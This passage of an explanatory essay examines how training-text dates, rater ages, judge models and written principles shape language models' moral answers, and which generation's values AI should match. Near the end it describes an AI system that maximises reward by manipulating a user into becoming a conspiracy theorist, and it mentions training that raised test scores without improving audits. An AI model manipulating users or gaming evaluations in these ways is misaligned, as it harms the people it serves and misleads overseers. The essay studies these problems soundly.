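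The experiment does not meet the last condition, as Yakura and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5.5 is more capable than talkie and was fine-tuned very differently, and these differences could account for some of the ten disagreements. They mention talkie's twin as a closer comparison but did not use it. They also describe the version of talkie they used inconsistently, saying in one place that it was tuned to follow instructions and in another that it was not. If they used the chat version, Claude's ratings may have influenced its verdicts.

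Still, the size of the contrast on subjects like interracial marriage is hard to explain without the training text. Talkie learned from text written when many American states banned such marriages, and no later step in its training would have taught it to oppose them.

### Asking a modern model to speak for the past

Researchers would not need to train models on period text if a modern model could accurately answer as a person of 1910. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* with passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They told GPT-4o the date of a passage and asked it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to estimate when a text was published, dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o 20 examples instead of one did not help. A small model trained only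 on books from 1880 to 1914 wrote less coherently, but the dates estimated for its continuations closely matched those estimated for the real books.

Fine-tuning worked better than prompting. After training on about two thousand passages from the period, GPT-4o-mini could fool the date-estimating model, but people were harder to fool. For a second test, the researchers picked subjects that people understood differently before the First World War, such as Alsace, which was then German. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on real answers from the period and showed experts four answers to each question, of which only one was authentic. The experts picked the authentic answer 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's 30% of the time. If the four had been indistinguishable, the experts would have picked each about 25% of the time.

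BookPAGE also fine-tuned modern models on period text, so their completions probably mix the values of the novels with those of the web pages used in pretraining. Novels of the 1950s and the 2010s could therefore differ more from each other than the fine-tuned models do.

Prompting has improved since 2025, at least in style. In the Chronologic tests, the writing GPT-4o produced for a given year looked on average 79 years too recent, while GPT-6 Astra's error was four years. Newer models are also much better at answering as a particular kind of person would have. On tasks such as writing a passage for a named magazine of 1903, GPT-6 Astra scored 71.4 and the chat version of talkie scored 32.9, on a scale where authentic answers average 90.

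Underwood and colleagues found that recent models still exaggerate how old prose departs from modern norms. The models' characters say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and women can become implausibly pious. Models asked to imitate pensioners similarly exaggerated their loneliness. A researcher who asked GPT-6 Astra for the moral views of 1900 might therefore get views further from today's than people actually held, and so overestimate how much values have changed.

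### Date, birth cohort and author age

These experiments make it very likely that the date of the training text can change a model's answers on moral subjects. The BookPAGE evidence is better controlled, but the shifts it shows are small and concern what models expect. The talkie results are more striking and involve verdicts on right and wrong. Neither provides much evidence about the effect of replacing 2015 text with 2025 text, which is closer to what a developer would do than the much longer jump from 1930 to today.

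Changing the date of the training text also changes which birth cohorts wrote it. Nearly everyone whose work is in talkie's corpus was born before 1915, while most people who write on the web were born decades later. If newer text makes a model more permissive, the experiment can't show whether everyone changed their minds or more permissive cohorts replaced earlier ones.

Human surveys can help explain some of a model's answers. If writers' views changed as Hout found Americans' views did, a model trained on newer text would be more accepting of premarital sex mainly because different people wrote the text. It would be more accepting of same-sex relations partly because some of the same people had changed what they write.

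Author age can also distort the comparison, since older text probably has older authors. In the worked example, text that 65-year-olds wrote in 2000 scored 34, and text that 25-year-olds wrote in 2020 scored 62. Of the 28-point difference, 12 points come from the date and 16 from the authors being 40 years younger. A researcher who compared two such corpora and ignored author age would attribute all 28 points to date, more than twice its actual effect.

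A series of models from different periods would at least show when answers changed. *ProgressGym* (Yang, 2024) presents 18 historical models, built from nine centuries of text, for testing AI systems meant to keep up with moral progress. Asking all of the models the same questions could show whether their answers changed steadily or in jumps, though only a small minority of people could write in the earliest centuries. Yakura and colleagues suggest a "century ladder" of models with cutoffs from 1900 to 2000, which would make it easier to separate the effect of the cutoff from the effects of a model's other features.

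Such a ladder would work better if each model learned from a window of years rather than from everything before a cutoff. Talkie's text ends in 1930 but does not all come from that year, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), and most of TypewriterLM's comes from the nineteenth century. If a corpus contains the same amount of text from every year since 1800, moving the cutoff forward by 20 years moves the average date by only ten. In the invented society, the model's answer would then rise by 6 points instead of 12. BookPAGE avoids this problem because each copy learns from the novels of only one decade.

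None of these experiments varies author age while keeping the text date fixed, but BookPAGE could be adapted to do so. The birth years of bestselling novelists are mostly public, so researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on 1990s novels by younger authors and another on 1990s novels by older ones. They could also train models only on authors who appear in more than one decade, such as Allen Drury, whose *Advise and Consent* is among the 1950s novels and whose *A Shade of Difference* is among those of the 1960s. If these models changed much less from decade to decade than models trained on all the novels, new authors would account for most of the change.

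The Blog Authorship Corpus would allow an even simpler test, because its posts all come from one website and are labelled with their authors' ages. One copy of a model could be trained on posts by bloggers aged 13 to 17 and another on posts by those aged 33 to 47. Researchers would have to match the two sets of posts by topic. The training need not be expensive, since Underwood and colleagues paid $29.50 to fine-tune a commercial model on roughly 200 passages. In the invented society, authors 25 years younger would raise the model's answer by 10 points. The test would show whether changing the authors' ages changes the model, but not whether youth or a later year of birth was responsible.

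## Rater studies: how fine-tuning changes a model's apparent generation

Hiring young raters can make a model answer like young people only if they judge answers differently from older raters and that difference remains after training. Researchers have mostly tested these two conditions separately, and seldom with the questions on which generations disagree most. Raters' judgments also can't account for all of the lean towards the young, since Santurkar and colleagues found a slight lean in OpenAI's base models, which aren't trained on ratings.

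### How old are the raters?

The best-known figures on rater age concern InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 that was among the models Liu and colleagues compared with survey respondents. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's replies. Of the 19 who answered an anonymous survey, 14 were under 35 and none was 65 or older. Depending on the ages of the 21 who didn't answer, between 35% and 88% of the contractors were under 35.

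Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of the respondents, and Americans 17%. Adults in the Philippines and Bangladesh are younger on average than American adults, so the team could be young compared with the American public and still be fairly typical in age for the raters' own countries. Young raters from such different countries don't form one generation by Mannheim's definition.

Data on nineteen people who worked for one company by early 2022 is weak evidence about who rates models in 2026, and later documents don't help much. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation for six series of models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. The documentation contained little information about how companies choose and train raters, or how raters' backgrounds might affect the data.

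Researchers who collect their own ratings usually publish the raters' ages. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) recruited 1,000 in the United States. The 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) were mostly American or British.

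| Raters | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (19 respondents) | 74% under 35 | None aged 65 or over |
| Ali and colleagues | 73% aged 40 or under | 4% over 60 |
| Lerner and colleagues | 45% under 38 | 12% aged 58 or over |
| Taubenfeld and colleagues (share of ratings) | 16% from people under 35 | 22% from people aged 55 or over |

So raters are often young, but a pool recruited online can also be mostly middle-aged.

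### Do older and younger raters judge differently?

Lerner and colleagues showed people pairs of social media comments that were nearly identical but mentioned different groups. In one pair, one comment asked how many Muslims lived in somebody's town and the other asked how many Lutherans did. Participants judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment and keep the other. They also predicted how the average American would answer.

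The results are odds ratios, where the odds of an answer are the probability that someone gives it divided by the probability that they don't. The odds of accepting unequal treatment of the two comments were 0.85 times as high for participants aged 38 or over as for younger participants. If younger participants accepted it 44% of the time, older ones would accept it about 40% of the time. When participants predicted whether the average American would accept it, the ratio was 1.27. If younger participants predicted acceptance 37% of the time, older ones would do so about 43% of the time.

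Older people in this study therefore favoured equal treatment slightly more than younger people did, but expected less support for it from the public. Lerner and colleagues' discussion reverses these age differences, which conflicts with their table and with how they interpret the ratios for race and education. A developer could ask raters for either judgment. Replacing young raters with older ones would teach a model to favour equal treatment more if the raters gave their own opinions, and less if they predicted the public's.

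Lerner and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both ratios, but these overstate the evidence because the analysis treated each person's answers on 20 pairs as independent. The answers clearly weren't independent, since 8.5% of participants wanted equal treatment for every pair they saw, often because they opposed moderation altogether.

Age made almost no difference to how harmful people found AI-generated images in *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024). In the study, 630 people rated the harmfulness of about 1,000 images from 0 to 4. The average score was 0.97 for Gen Z and 0.96 for both Millennials and Generation X (born between the mid-1960s and about 1980). The probability that a Gen Z rater would give a higher score than a Generation X rater was 0.503, where 0.5 would mean no difference.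 The figure for women compared with men was 0.55. The study had no separate group for pensioners.

Groups with equal average ratings can still disagree about particular images, so Rastogi and colleagues also compared how much the members of a group agreed with each other and with outsiders. They expressed this as a ratio, which is above 1 when members agree more with each other than with outsiders. The three generations had ratios between 0.97 and 1.05, but Black members of Gen Z had a ratio of 1.38. A developer who balanced raters by age alone could still miss the people whose judgments are most distinctive.

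Taubenfeld and colleagues asked people to choose between two courses of action in 2,262 everyday dilemmas, with ten people judging each. In one, a manager who fears layoffs can either admit this to a worried team or hide it. Raters aged 18 to 34 chose the more empathetic option 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% in the older groups. On assertiveness, impulsiveness and control of emotions, the age groups differed by at most 5 percentage points. These are averages over many dilemmas, so opposite age differences in individual dilemmas could cancel out.

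Ali and colleagues found that people aged 51 to 60 rated replies as 40.6% less helpful, by the study's measure, than people aged 18 to 30 did. Age had no significant effect on ratings of the other four qualities, which were toxicity, stereotyping, sensitivity and emotional awareness. The difference in helpfulness might not matter for training on comparisons, because a rater who scores every reply one point lower than a younger colleague still ranks the replies in the same order.

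The subject matter probably explains why these differences are so small. Raters seldom face questions like the one about casual sex, on which generations differ widely. Ouyang and colleagues report that only about 1.1% of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were requests for a moral judgment. Young and old raters could disagree strongly about those few prompts and agree about nearly everything else. A study of toxic comments or violent images would not detect that disagreement, but a survey of the finished model might.

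### How a small difference between raters can grow

The effect of a difference between raters also depends on the training method. Suppose that a reply to a moral question can take side A or side B, and that a fraction p of raters prefer A. A reward model that has learned this preference exactly will score A above B by ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). OpenAI then trained InstructGPT to maximise the score minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started with. If such training ran to completion, the result would be

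odds of A after training = odds of A before training × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

where β is the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, which makes the exponent 50.

Suppose the model starts out evenly divided, and 52% of young raters prefer A but 48% of old raters do. With young raters, the odds of A become (52 ÷ 48)^50, or about 55 to 1, so the model takes side A about 98% of the time. With old raters, it takes side A about 2% of the time. A 4-percentage-point difference between the raters becomes a 96-point difference between the models. But if 72% of young raters and 68% of old raters prefer A, the model almost always takes side A with either group of raters.

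Real training stops well before this point, and a real reward model doesn't learn p exactly, so the formula overstates the effect. But it shows why rater age could matter a lot on evenly divided questions and hardly at all on others, and how fine-tuning can produce answers more extreme than any age group's average.

Finished models give lopsided advice. Taubenfeld and colleagues told 25 models to commit to one option in each dilemma, without specifying which, and sampled 20 answers per dilemma from each model. Where people were evenly divided, a model gave the same recommendation more than 91% of the time on average. Even among ten models from different families, agreement never fell below 83%. The experiment can't show whether the raters, the pretraining text or something else caused the agreement.

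### Training on different groups' ratings

Ali and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on ratings from different demographic groups, but they did not compare age groups. Their participants rated replies to prompts about gender, and the researchers used these ratings to train the models with direct preference optimization. They compared women with men, liberals with conservatives, and white with Black participants. They left out age because it had shown no consistent effect on ratings of toxicity or emotional awareness, the two qualities they used for training.

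GPT-4o-mini scored the fine-tuned models' replies:

| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|
| Women's instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

The identity of the raters can change a model, but in this experiment it mattered less than how the researchers combined the ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 compared with no fine-tuning, while training on the majority's verdict reduced it by only 0.158. That difference is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's.

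Majority voting would especially reduce the influence of older raters. Each reply had about three raters, and 4% of participants were over 60. If raters were chosen at random, people over 60 would form a majority for only about one reply in 200. Using every rating would give them 4% of the influence.

The researchers could have compared ratings by age, since the study had 140 participants over 50, about as many as the 138 Black participants whose ratings they used for the comparison by ethnicity. Similar average ratings were not a strong reason to leave age out, because young and old people can give the same average toxicity rating and still disagree about which replies are toxic.

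The scores also depend on GPT-4o-mini's standard of toxicity. Ali and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with human experts 85% of the time. Still, a model trained on women's ratings may look less toxic partly because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to women's than to men's.

Lerner and colleagues trained small classifiers, not chatbots, separately on younger and older people's answers. The classifiers were trained to predict what participants thought the average American would say about pairs of comments. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy; guessing would score 50%.

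| Answers used for training | Tested on people under 38 | Tested on people 38 or over |
|---|---|---|
| People under 38 | 60.5% | 62.9% |
| People 38 or over | 55.0% | 59.1% |
| Everyone | 60.0% | 66.0% |

The classifier trained on younger people's answers predicted older people's answers better than the one trained on older people's answers. The raters' ages affected the classifier, but training on an age group's answers did not reliably make its predictions match that group. Lerner and colleagues suggest that the amount of data and the level of disagreement within each group may have contributed to this result.

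### What fine-tuning changes inside a model

Comparing base and fine-tuned versions of a model shows the effect of fine-tuning as a whole, and the raters are only one part of that. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched the internal activity of seven base models and their fine-tuned versions for five concerns that some psychologists consider basic to morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity.

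For each concern, they averaged a model's internal activity while it processed short scenarios about that concern, then subtracted the average for other scenarios to get a direction in the model's internal space. They then checked whether Reddit posts that people had labelled with a concern, such as care, lay further along the matching direction than other posts.

All seven base models could separate the posts in this way for all five concerns, so they had learned the distinctions before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then changed the distinctions differently across model families, sharpening the one for care in Llama 3.1 8B and the one for sanctity in Mistral 7B, but weakening all five in Qwen2.5 7B. If young raters had affected every model in the same way, we might expect more similar changes. But the developers' instructions and methods differed too, and nobody outside the companies knows whether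 the raters were equally young.

The measure also shows only how well a model recognises a moral concern, not whether its answers support it. To test whether recognition is linked to answers, Yu and colleagues pushed the models' activity along the direction for each concern. Answers to a moral questionnaire shifted predictably in 68 of 70 combinations of model and concern. Among the models tested, fine-tuning made the Llama and Mistral models more responsive to these pushes and the Qwen models less responsive.

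### Instructions, screening and careless answers

A developer's instructions can make young and old raters give the same verdict whatever they believe. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Its guidelines for those evaluations said that harmlessness included avoiding biased language against particular groups. A 60-year-old and a 25-year-old who followed those guidelines would both mark down a sexist joke, even if only one of them found it funny.

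Screening can also narrow the range of views. OpenAI tested candidates on how well their rankings and flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers', with a flexible cutoff at 75% agreement. For legal reasons, it couldn't select people by demographic group. Suppose the researchers would answer 60 to the moral question in the invented society example, and they hire only people who answer between 50 and 70. Every 65-year-old they hire will then answer above 46, the average for that age group. A table of raters' ages would show that the team included older people, but not that their answers were unusual for their age.

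Training in a company's policies seems to matter much more than age. Five experts trained in safety policy had judged each image in Rastogi and colleagues' study. For about a quarter of the images, most experts considered the image safe but the more diverse group considered it unsafe. That share would probably be lower for ordinary images, because the researchers deliberately chose many on which experts disagreed. The researchers also didn't know the experts' ages, so age could account for some of the gap.

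Some ratings don't reflect a preference. On one of the two platforms that Lerner and colleagues used, only 140 of the first 500 submissions were acceptable, and many of the rest seemed to come from bots or people who made no effort. Careless answers make age differences look smaller. If a quarter of each age group in the invented society answered at random, with an average rating of 50, the gap between 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds would shrink from 16 points to 12.

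Random answers can also create an apparent preference that no rater holds. If ten raters choose between two replies by tossing coins, one reply will get more votes about three times in four. A reward model trained on thousands of similar prompts will average out most of this noise. It will average out less on rare subjects, and requests for moral judgments were rare in InstructGPT's data.

### Model judges and written principles

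Developers increasingly use models to do work that raters used to do. Chalkidis describes how a developer can prompt a model to answer according to a list of objectives, then train another model to prefer those answers to ones written without the list. A model can also judge which of two replies is better. Raters' ages do not affect these verdicts directly, but age can still influence them through the people who wrote the objectives and through the human text, and usually human ratings, that the judging model learned from.

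The influence of the judge should depend on how much the principles leave open. As a rough approximation,

verdict = s × answer the principles imply + (1 − s) × judge's own leaning

where s is 1 if the principles settle the question and 0 if they don't touch on it. Suppose the judge is the finished model from the worked example, which answers 60, and the principles imply 54, the average of the public in 2020. If s is 0.5, the verdicts point to 57. If a new model learns to answer 57 and becomes the next judge, the following model will answer 55.5, and the skew will keep shrinking. If s is 0, every later model will answer 60. Young raters hired once, years ago, could then still influence models that no human has rated on that question.

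The principles that companies publish are often broad. Chalkidis found that the documents for all six model series listed helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness as objectives. The documents rarely explained how to rank these objectives when they conflict, and it was often unclear who had chosen them. The objectives don't settle whether casual sex is justifiable, so a judge that applied them would have to rely largely on its own leaning, which can come from pretraining, as it did in Christian and colleagues' reward models.

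More specific principles would shift influence from the judge to the people who write them. Forty raters can average out one person's unusual opinion, but one person who drafts a sentence about sexual ethics could affect every verdict on the subject. Unlike the raters' combined judgments, that sentence is short enough for people of all ages to read and criticise before the developer uses it.

Developers can also train a model on the principles themselves. Anthropic's constitution for Claude describes how the model should act and why. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports experiments on older Claude models. Training on documents about the constitution reduced misbehaviour, as did training on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training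 on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

These experiments measured misbehaviour, not closeness to any age group. But they suggest that training a model on principles and the reasons for them can affect its behaviour in situations that the training text doesn't cover. The people who write a constitution may therefore influence a model's answers to moral questions that they never discussed.

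A model's agreement with a principle is weak evidence that the model will act on it. In a study by Taubenfeld and colleagues, all 25 models scored in the lower half of a self-report scale of impulsiveness. But in dilemmas where people disagreed, most of the models recommended the impulsive option more than half the time.

An experiment could separate the influence of the principles from that of the judge model. Researchers would ask people in their twenties and people in their sixties to write separate sets of principles on subjects such as sex, religion and family duty. Two judge models would each apply both sets, and researchers would fine-tune a copy of the same base model on each of the four sets of verdicts. If the copies differed mainly by judge, changing who writes the principles would do little to correct a skew. If they differed mainly by principles, the writers' ages would matter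 more than the judge's training.

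## Which generation's values should an AI system be aligned to?

A developer who knew exactly where a model's value skew came from, and could remove it at will, would still have to decide what the model should answer instead. In the invented society of 2020, an answer of 54 would match the public's average, 62 the 25-year-olds and 46 the 65-year-olds. The developer could also aim for the answer people would give after more thought, or the answer the public will give in 2040, or decide that the model shouldn't pick a number at all.

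### Matching the present public

Liu, Kaneko and Chu, who compared models with successive survey waves, assume that models should reflect contemporary opinion. Since no model can match every country at once, they hypothesise that the ideal goal is the average of human answers across countries. They offer little argument for either position. Their point that historical conditions keep reshaping how people think helps explain why opinion changes, but it doesn't justify making models match current opinion.

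A better argument for matching a model to the public is that the alternatives have less authority. If a model doesn't match the public on a contested question, its answer comes from the company's staff, its raters or whoever wrote the training text, and nobody chose those people to speak for a country. One objection is that the public can be badly wrong. Many past societies accepted slavery, and a model matched to them would have defended it. A developer in such a society would probably have defended it too, so letting the developer decide would have offered little protection. Something other than the developer's opinion might still have done better.

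Public opinion also doesn't determine a single answer. In 2022, 42% of Britons found casual sex justifiable. A model that followed the majority would not call it justifiable, but would reverse its answer once the share passed 50%, even if hardly anyone had changed their mind that year. Ali and colleagues describe two alternatives that Sorensen and colleagues proposed in 2024. A model could vary its answers in proportion to the population's views, or give several reasonable answers at once. If its answers varied, two people who asked the same question could get opposite advice. Giving several answers suits a conversation better, but somebody has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and generations disagree about that too.

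### Weighting the generations

Matching the public gives large generations more influence than small ones. If 70% of the adults in the invented society were 65 and 30% were 25, the public's average would be 50.8 instead of 54. A developer could give the two age groups equal weight and keep the target at 54, but then each 25-year-old would count more than twice as much as each 65-year-old.

The effect of weighting age groups equally also depends on where researchers draw the boundaries between them. Liu and colleagues used six age groups, the oldest being everyone aged 65 or over. With equal weights, that group would have a sixth of the influence. Splitting it into people aged 65 to 74 and people aged 75 or over would give the same people two sevenths.

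Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, discuss a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi that other researchers have used to justify adding up preferences. It assumes that each person, and the AI system, ranks outcomes consistently enough for a number, called a utility, to represent how good each outcome is. It also assumes that the system prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does. The system's utility for an outcome x must then be

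U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where U₁ is the first person's utility, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on. The theorem leaves the weights open, so it doesn't settle how much a 25-year-old should count compared with a 65-year-old. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. Somebody who had to choose without knowing which person they would turn out to be should, in his view, treat every possibility as equally likely. This reasoning favours counting people equally, whatever the size of their generation.

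Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people often can't rank their own options on a single scale, and that comparing different people's scales is harder still. They suggest that developers should sometimes give extra weight to the people most affected by a decision, for example by choosing raters directly exposed to a particular harm. Older people's views might then get more weight on questions about care homes, and younger people's on student debt. This seems reasonable for practical questions, but it gives little guidance on questions such as whether casual sex is justifiable.

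### Adapting to the user's age

A chatbot usually talks to one person at a time, so it could try to match the values of that person's generation. Liu and colleagues give some reasons for this. They think a model that ignores older people's traditional beliefs may treat them with less respect. They also worry that older adults, who tend to trust established organisations more, may be less prepared to spot false information from a chatbot that seems credible.

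Liu and colleagues reject having a model copy each age group's average values. For example, fewer older people than younger ones get information from social media, but many still do, and a model that assumed they don't would be stereotyping them. Liu and colleagues recommend that a model track how well the user is following, and explain more or use fewer new words only when the user seems confused.

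That is good advice for explaining things, but it is harder to apply to moral judgments. A chatbot can tell from a user's confusion that an explanation was too short, but not which moral view the user holds. If it gave British users the majority view of their generation on casual sex, it would contradict a third of Gen Z users and 12% of Pre-War users. A user's comment that they are a devout Catholic is much better evidence of their views than their date of birth.

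Even a correct guess has a drawback, because users would mostly hear what people their own age already think. Mannheim expected older people to become more open to younger people's influence when society changes fast. A chatbot that returned each generation's own views would not contribute to that influence.

### When a gap recurs and when it dies out

If a model leans towards young people's views, how unfair that is depends partly on why young and old people differ. If the gap is an age effect, meaning that people's views change as they get older, a model that answers like a 25-year-old will be close to everyone's views at one stage of life and far from them at another, so it treats everyone equally over a whole life. Today's pensioners are an exception, because chatbots didn't exist when they were 25.

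If the gap is a cohort effect, the values of people born in 1940 will stay far from the model's answers for the rest of their lives. The gap will eventually close without any correction, but only because the people it disadvantaged have died. A developer who wants to be fair to living generations therefore has more reason to correct the gap quickly if it is a cohort effect.

The kind of change also determines how soon a fixed target goes out of date. Suppose a developer matches a model to the public of 2020, at 54, and the causes of any period effect stop that year. If half the public is always 25 and the other half 65, the public's average in 2040 will be:

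| Account | Public in 2040 | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| No age effect | 62 | 8 |
| No cohort effect | 54 | 0 |
| No period effect | 66 | 12 |

After 20 years, the model will still match the public perfectly if there is no cohort effect, but new cohorts will have moved the average by 12 points if there is no period effect. All of these accounts fit the 2000 and 2020 surveys equally well, so the developer can't use the surveys to tell how often the model will need updating.

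### Are later values better?

A trend shows where opinion is heading, but we need a standard other than the date to conclude that opinion is improving. Some people might welcome a lean towards the young because the young are closer to what society will think next, but that doesn't by itself show that their values are better.

American opinion on marijuana illustrates the difficulty of treating later values as better. Support for legalisation fell during the 1980s and then rose. If later opinion were better simply because it was later, legalisation would have been a worse idea in 1989 than in 1980, and then a better one as support rose.

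Moral history also tends to look like progress to the generation looking back on it. If a society's values drifted at random, its values 300 years ago would usually be further from today's than its values 50 years ago. People judging both by today's values would see improvement, even though the change had no direction.

Some changes in values can be justified by much more than being recent. The abolition of slavery ended enormous suffering, and enslaved people had objected to slavery long before most lawmakers listened. This argument from suffering and consent was just as good in 1700, when far fewer people accepted it.

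How a view spreads may be weak evidence of its merits. Many Americans who came to accept same-sex relations had once disapproved of them, so they had held both views and settled on the newer one. Few made the same switch on premarital sex. But adults also change their minds because of propaganda or social pressure, and a new cohort may have learned something its grandparents had no chance to learn. The share of a change that came from cohort replacement therefore doesn't settle whether the change was for the better.

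### Predicting where values will go

The ProgressGym project treats moral change as something an AI system could learn to follow or predict. In its tests, a historical model stands in for the people of each century, and the AI system learns from that model's answers. One test scores how closely the system matches the current century. Another gives extra credit for closeness to later centuries. A third also trains the historical model on the system's output, so the system can influence the model it learns from. The researchers measure values with 5,104 questions, combined into 19 scores.

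The early results are mixed. With direct preference optimization, systems that kept up with the current century scored 31.7 on the prediction test, compared with 31.3 and 30.1 for systems trained on preferences projected into the future. With a reward model, the best projection scored 29.5, compared with 23.3 for keeping up. The ProgressGym paper calls these results "merely exploratory". Its historical texts are overwhelmingly in English, and its stand-ins reflect historical trends only to a limited extent.

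Scoring closeness to later centuries as progress means assuming that later values are better, whatever they are. If the texts came from a country that slid into dictatorship, the prediction test would give a system a higher score for early answers in favor of dictatorship. The researchers nevertheless describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, on the grounds that it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress.

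Projections also fail eventually. In the invented society, the public's average rises by 0.6 points a year and would reach 100, the top of the scale, in about 2097. The trend has to slow or stop by then, and the past data don't show when.

The best argument for this approach is that a model matched to today's public will reproduce today's moral mistakes, including those that hardly anyone has noticed. A developer could treat predictions of later generations' values as warnings without adopting those values. If later generations seem likely to condemn a common practice, people have a reason to examine the arguments against it now.

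### What people would want on reflection

The best-known proposal for avoiding the mistakes of the present relies on reflection rather than on values from a particular date. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a future superintelligent AI should start from what humankind would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. He thought the programmers deserved no more of a vote than anybody else.

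In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. He would ask for box B if he knew this. Yudkowsky extends the idea from facts to morals. If Fred wants to kill somebody he hates, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become less hateful, his extrapolated wishes would not include the murder.

Yudkowsky's proposal would weigh the wishes of improved versions of people by strength and clarity as well as by number. A strong and clear wish of 10% of humanity could therefore outweigh a weak and confused wish of 60%. He also suggested that the AI should need much more agreement to steer people towards a particular future than to steer them away from a narrow danger, and that it should not guess when it can't predict people's wishes reliably. He soon had doubts about building in these agreement rules from the start,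 because they could make it too hard for people to improve on the programmers' first design.

Reflection would probably bring generations closer together on questions where they disagree about facts. If older people opposed casual sex only because they overestimated the risk of disease, better information would change their minds. But Mannheim thought that people interpret later experience through a worldview they formed when young. If he was right, the people of 1930 and the people of 2020 might still disagree after reflection, and the developer would still have to choose between generations.

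Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is far from clear how to put such ideals into practice. They point out that people's values also drift, or change when people deliberately take up a new way of life. In those cases, the later values aren't better informed than the earlier ones, so asking what people would want with more information doesn't settle which values to use.

Telling people what they would value after more reflection also risks disrespecting them. Yudkowsky warns that a person who claims to be helping a friend should not go beyond what the friend would readily agree with. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept that. He thought an AI needed different precautions, partly because a powerful system that simply granted wishes could be deadly. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a chatbot giving advice. If a chatbot told a 70-year-old what she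 would think about sex after enough reflection, she would have good reason to object, and nobody could check the prediction, because the more reflective version of her doesn't exist.

### People not yet born

Future people might outnumber the living many times over. Yudkowsky mentions trillions of lives or more, compared with the six billion people alive when he wrote. If only one trillion people were still to come and everyone's preferences counted equally, those six billion would have about 0.6% of the total weight.

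He nevertheless starts from the wishes of people now alive, because he thinks at least some of the key decisions are rightfully theirs. Future people then count to the extent that the living, on reflection, would care about them. The living might care too little, as people often have when their choices affected their descendants.

Future people's values depend partly on what living people do, so giving future people a direct vote wouldn't solve the problem. A company that promises its model will match the values of the public in 2080 could try to predict those values, or it could build a model that persuades the next two generations to agree with it. Either approach could keep the promise, so the promise doesn't determine which values the company should choose.

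Future people's interests are a better guide than their opinions. Whatever they come to think about sex or religion, they will need clean water and want to be able to change the rules they inherit. That wish gives developers a reason to keep AI systems correctable, even if they are confident that today's answers are right.

### Principles and roles instead of opinions

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system to the standards of its role instead of to people's preferences. Under this proposal, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant. In their view, preferences come from people's values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what matters to someone but can be mistaken or badly expressed.

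They argue that fine-tuning already works somewhat like this. A rater usually judges whether a reply is harmless or truthful, not whether they personally like it. In their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what the user values. It helps the user make an informed choice when the options are hard to compare, leaves the user free to change, and refuses to harm other people.

An assistant that met these standards would seldom need to rate casual sex from 1 to 10. If a user asked whether to sleep with someone, it could ask what matters to the user, mention the risks and the other person's feelings, and leave the decision to the user. The ages of the people who wrote its training text could still affect which considerations it mentioned first, but that would leave the user more room to disagree than a skewed verdict would.

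Some questions need a verdict, however, such as whether to help a teenager hide a relationship from strict parents. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people affected by a system to negotiate its standards. If these people don't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers could use standards that people would hypothetically agree to, or that those who can't agree could use separate systems, provided these do little harm to others. They also expect people to agree on standards more easily than on how to rank every possible outcome.

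This reply is convincing for rules that nearly everyone can accept, such as a ban on helping with fraud, but weaker for the teenager's question. Grandparents, parents and teenagers may all accept that an assistant should "respect the family" and then disagree about what that requires. The negotiators' ages would then matter, and people not yet born can't take part. Still, in everyday use this target depends less than the others on choosing one generation, because a good assistant can leave many contested questions to the user.

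### When the model changes the people it should match

All of these targets become harder to define if models influence opinion. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for a single user in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob would dislike the first exposure (−100), but after becoming a conspiracy theorist he would like each further one (+100). Over three steps the total is +100, so a system that maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction, as he feels it at each step, will turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

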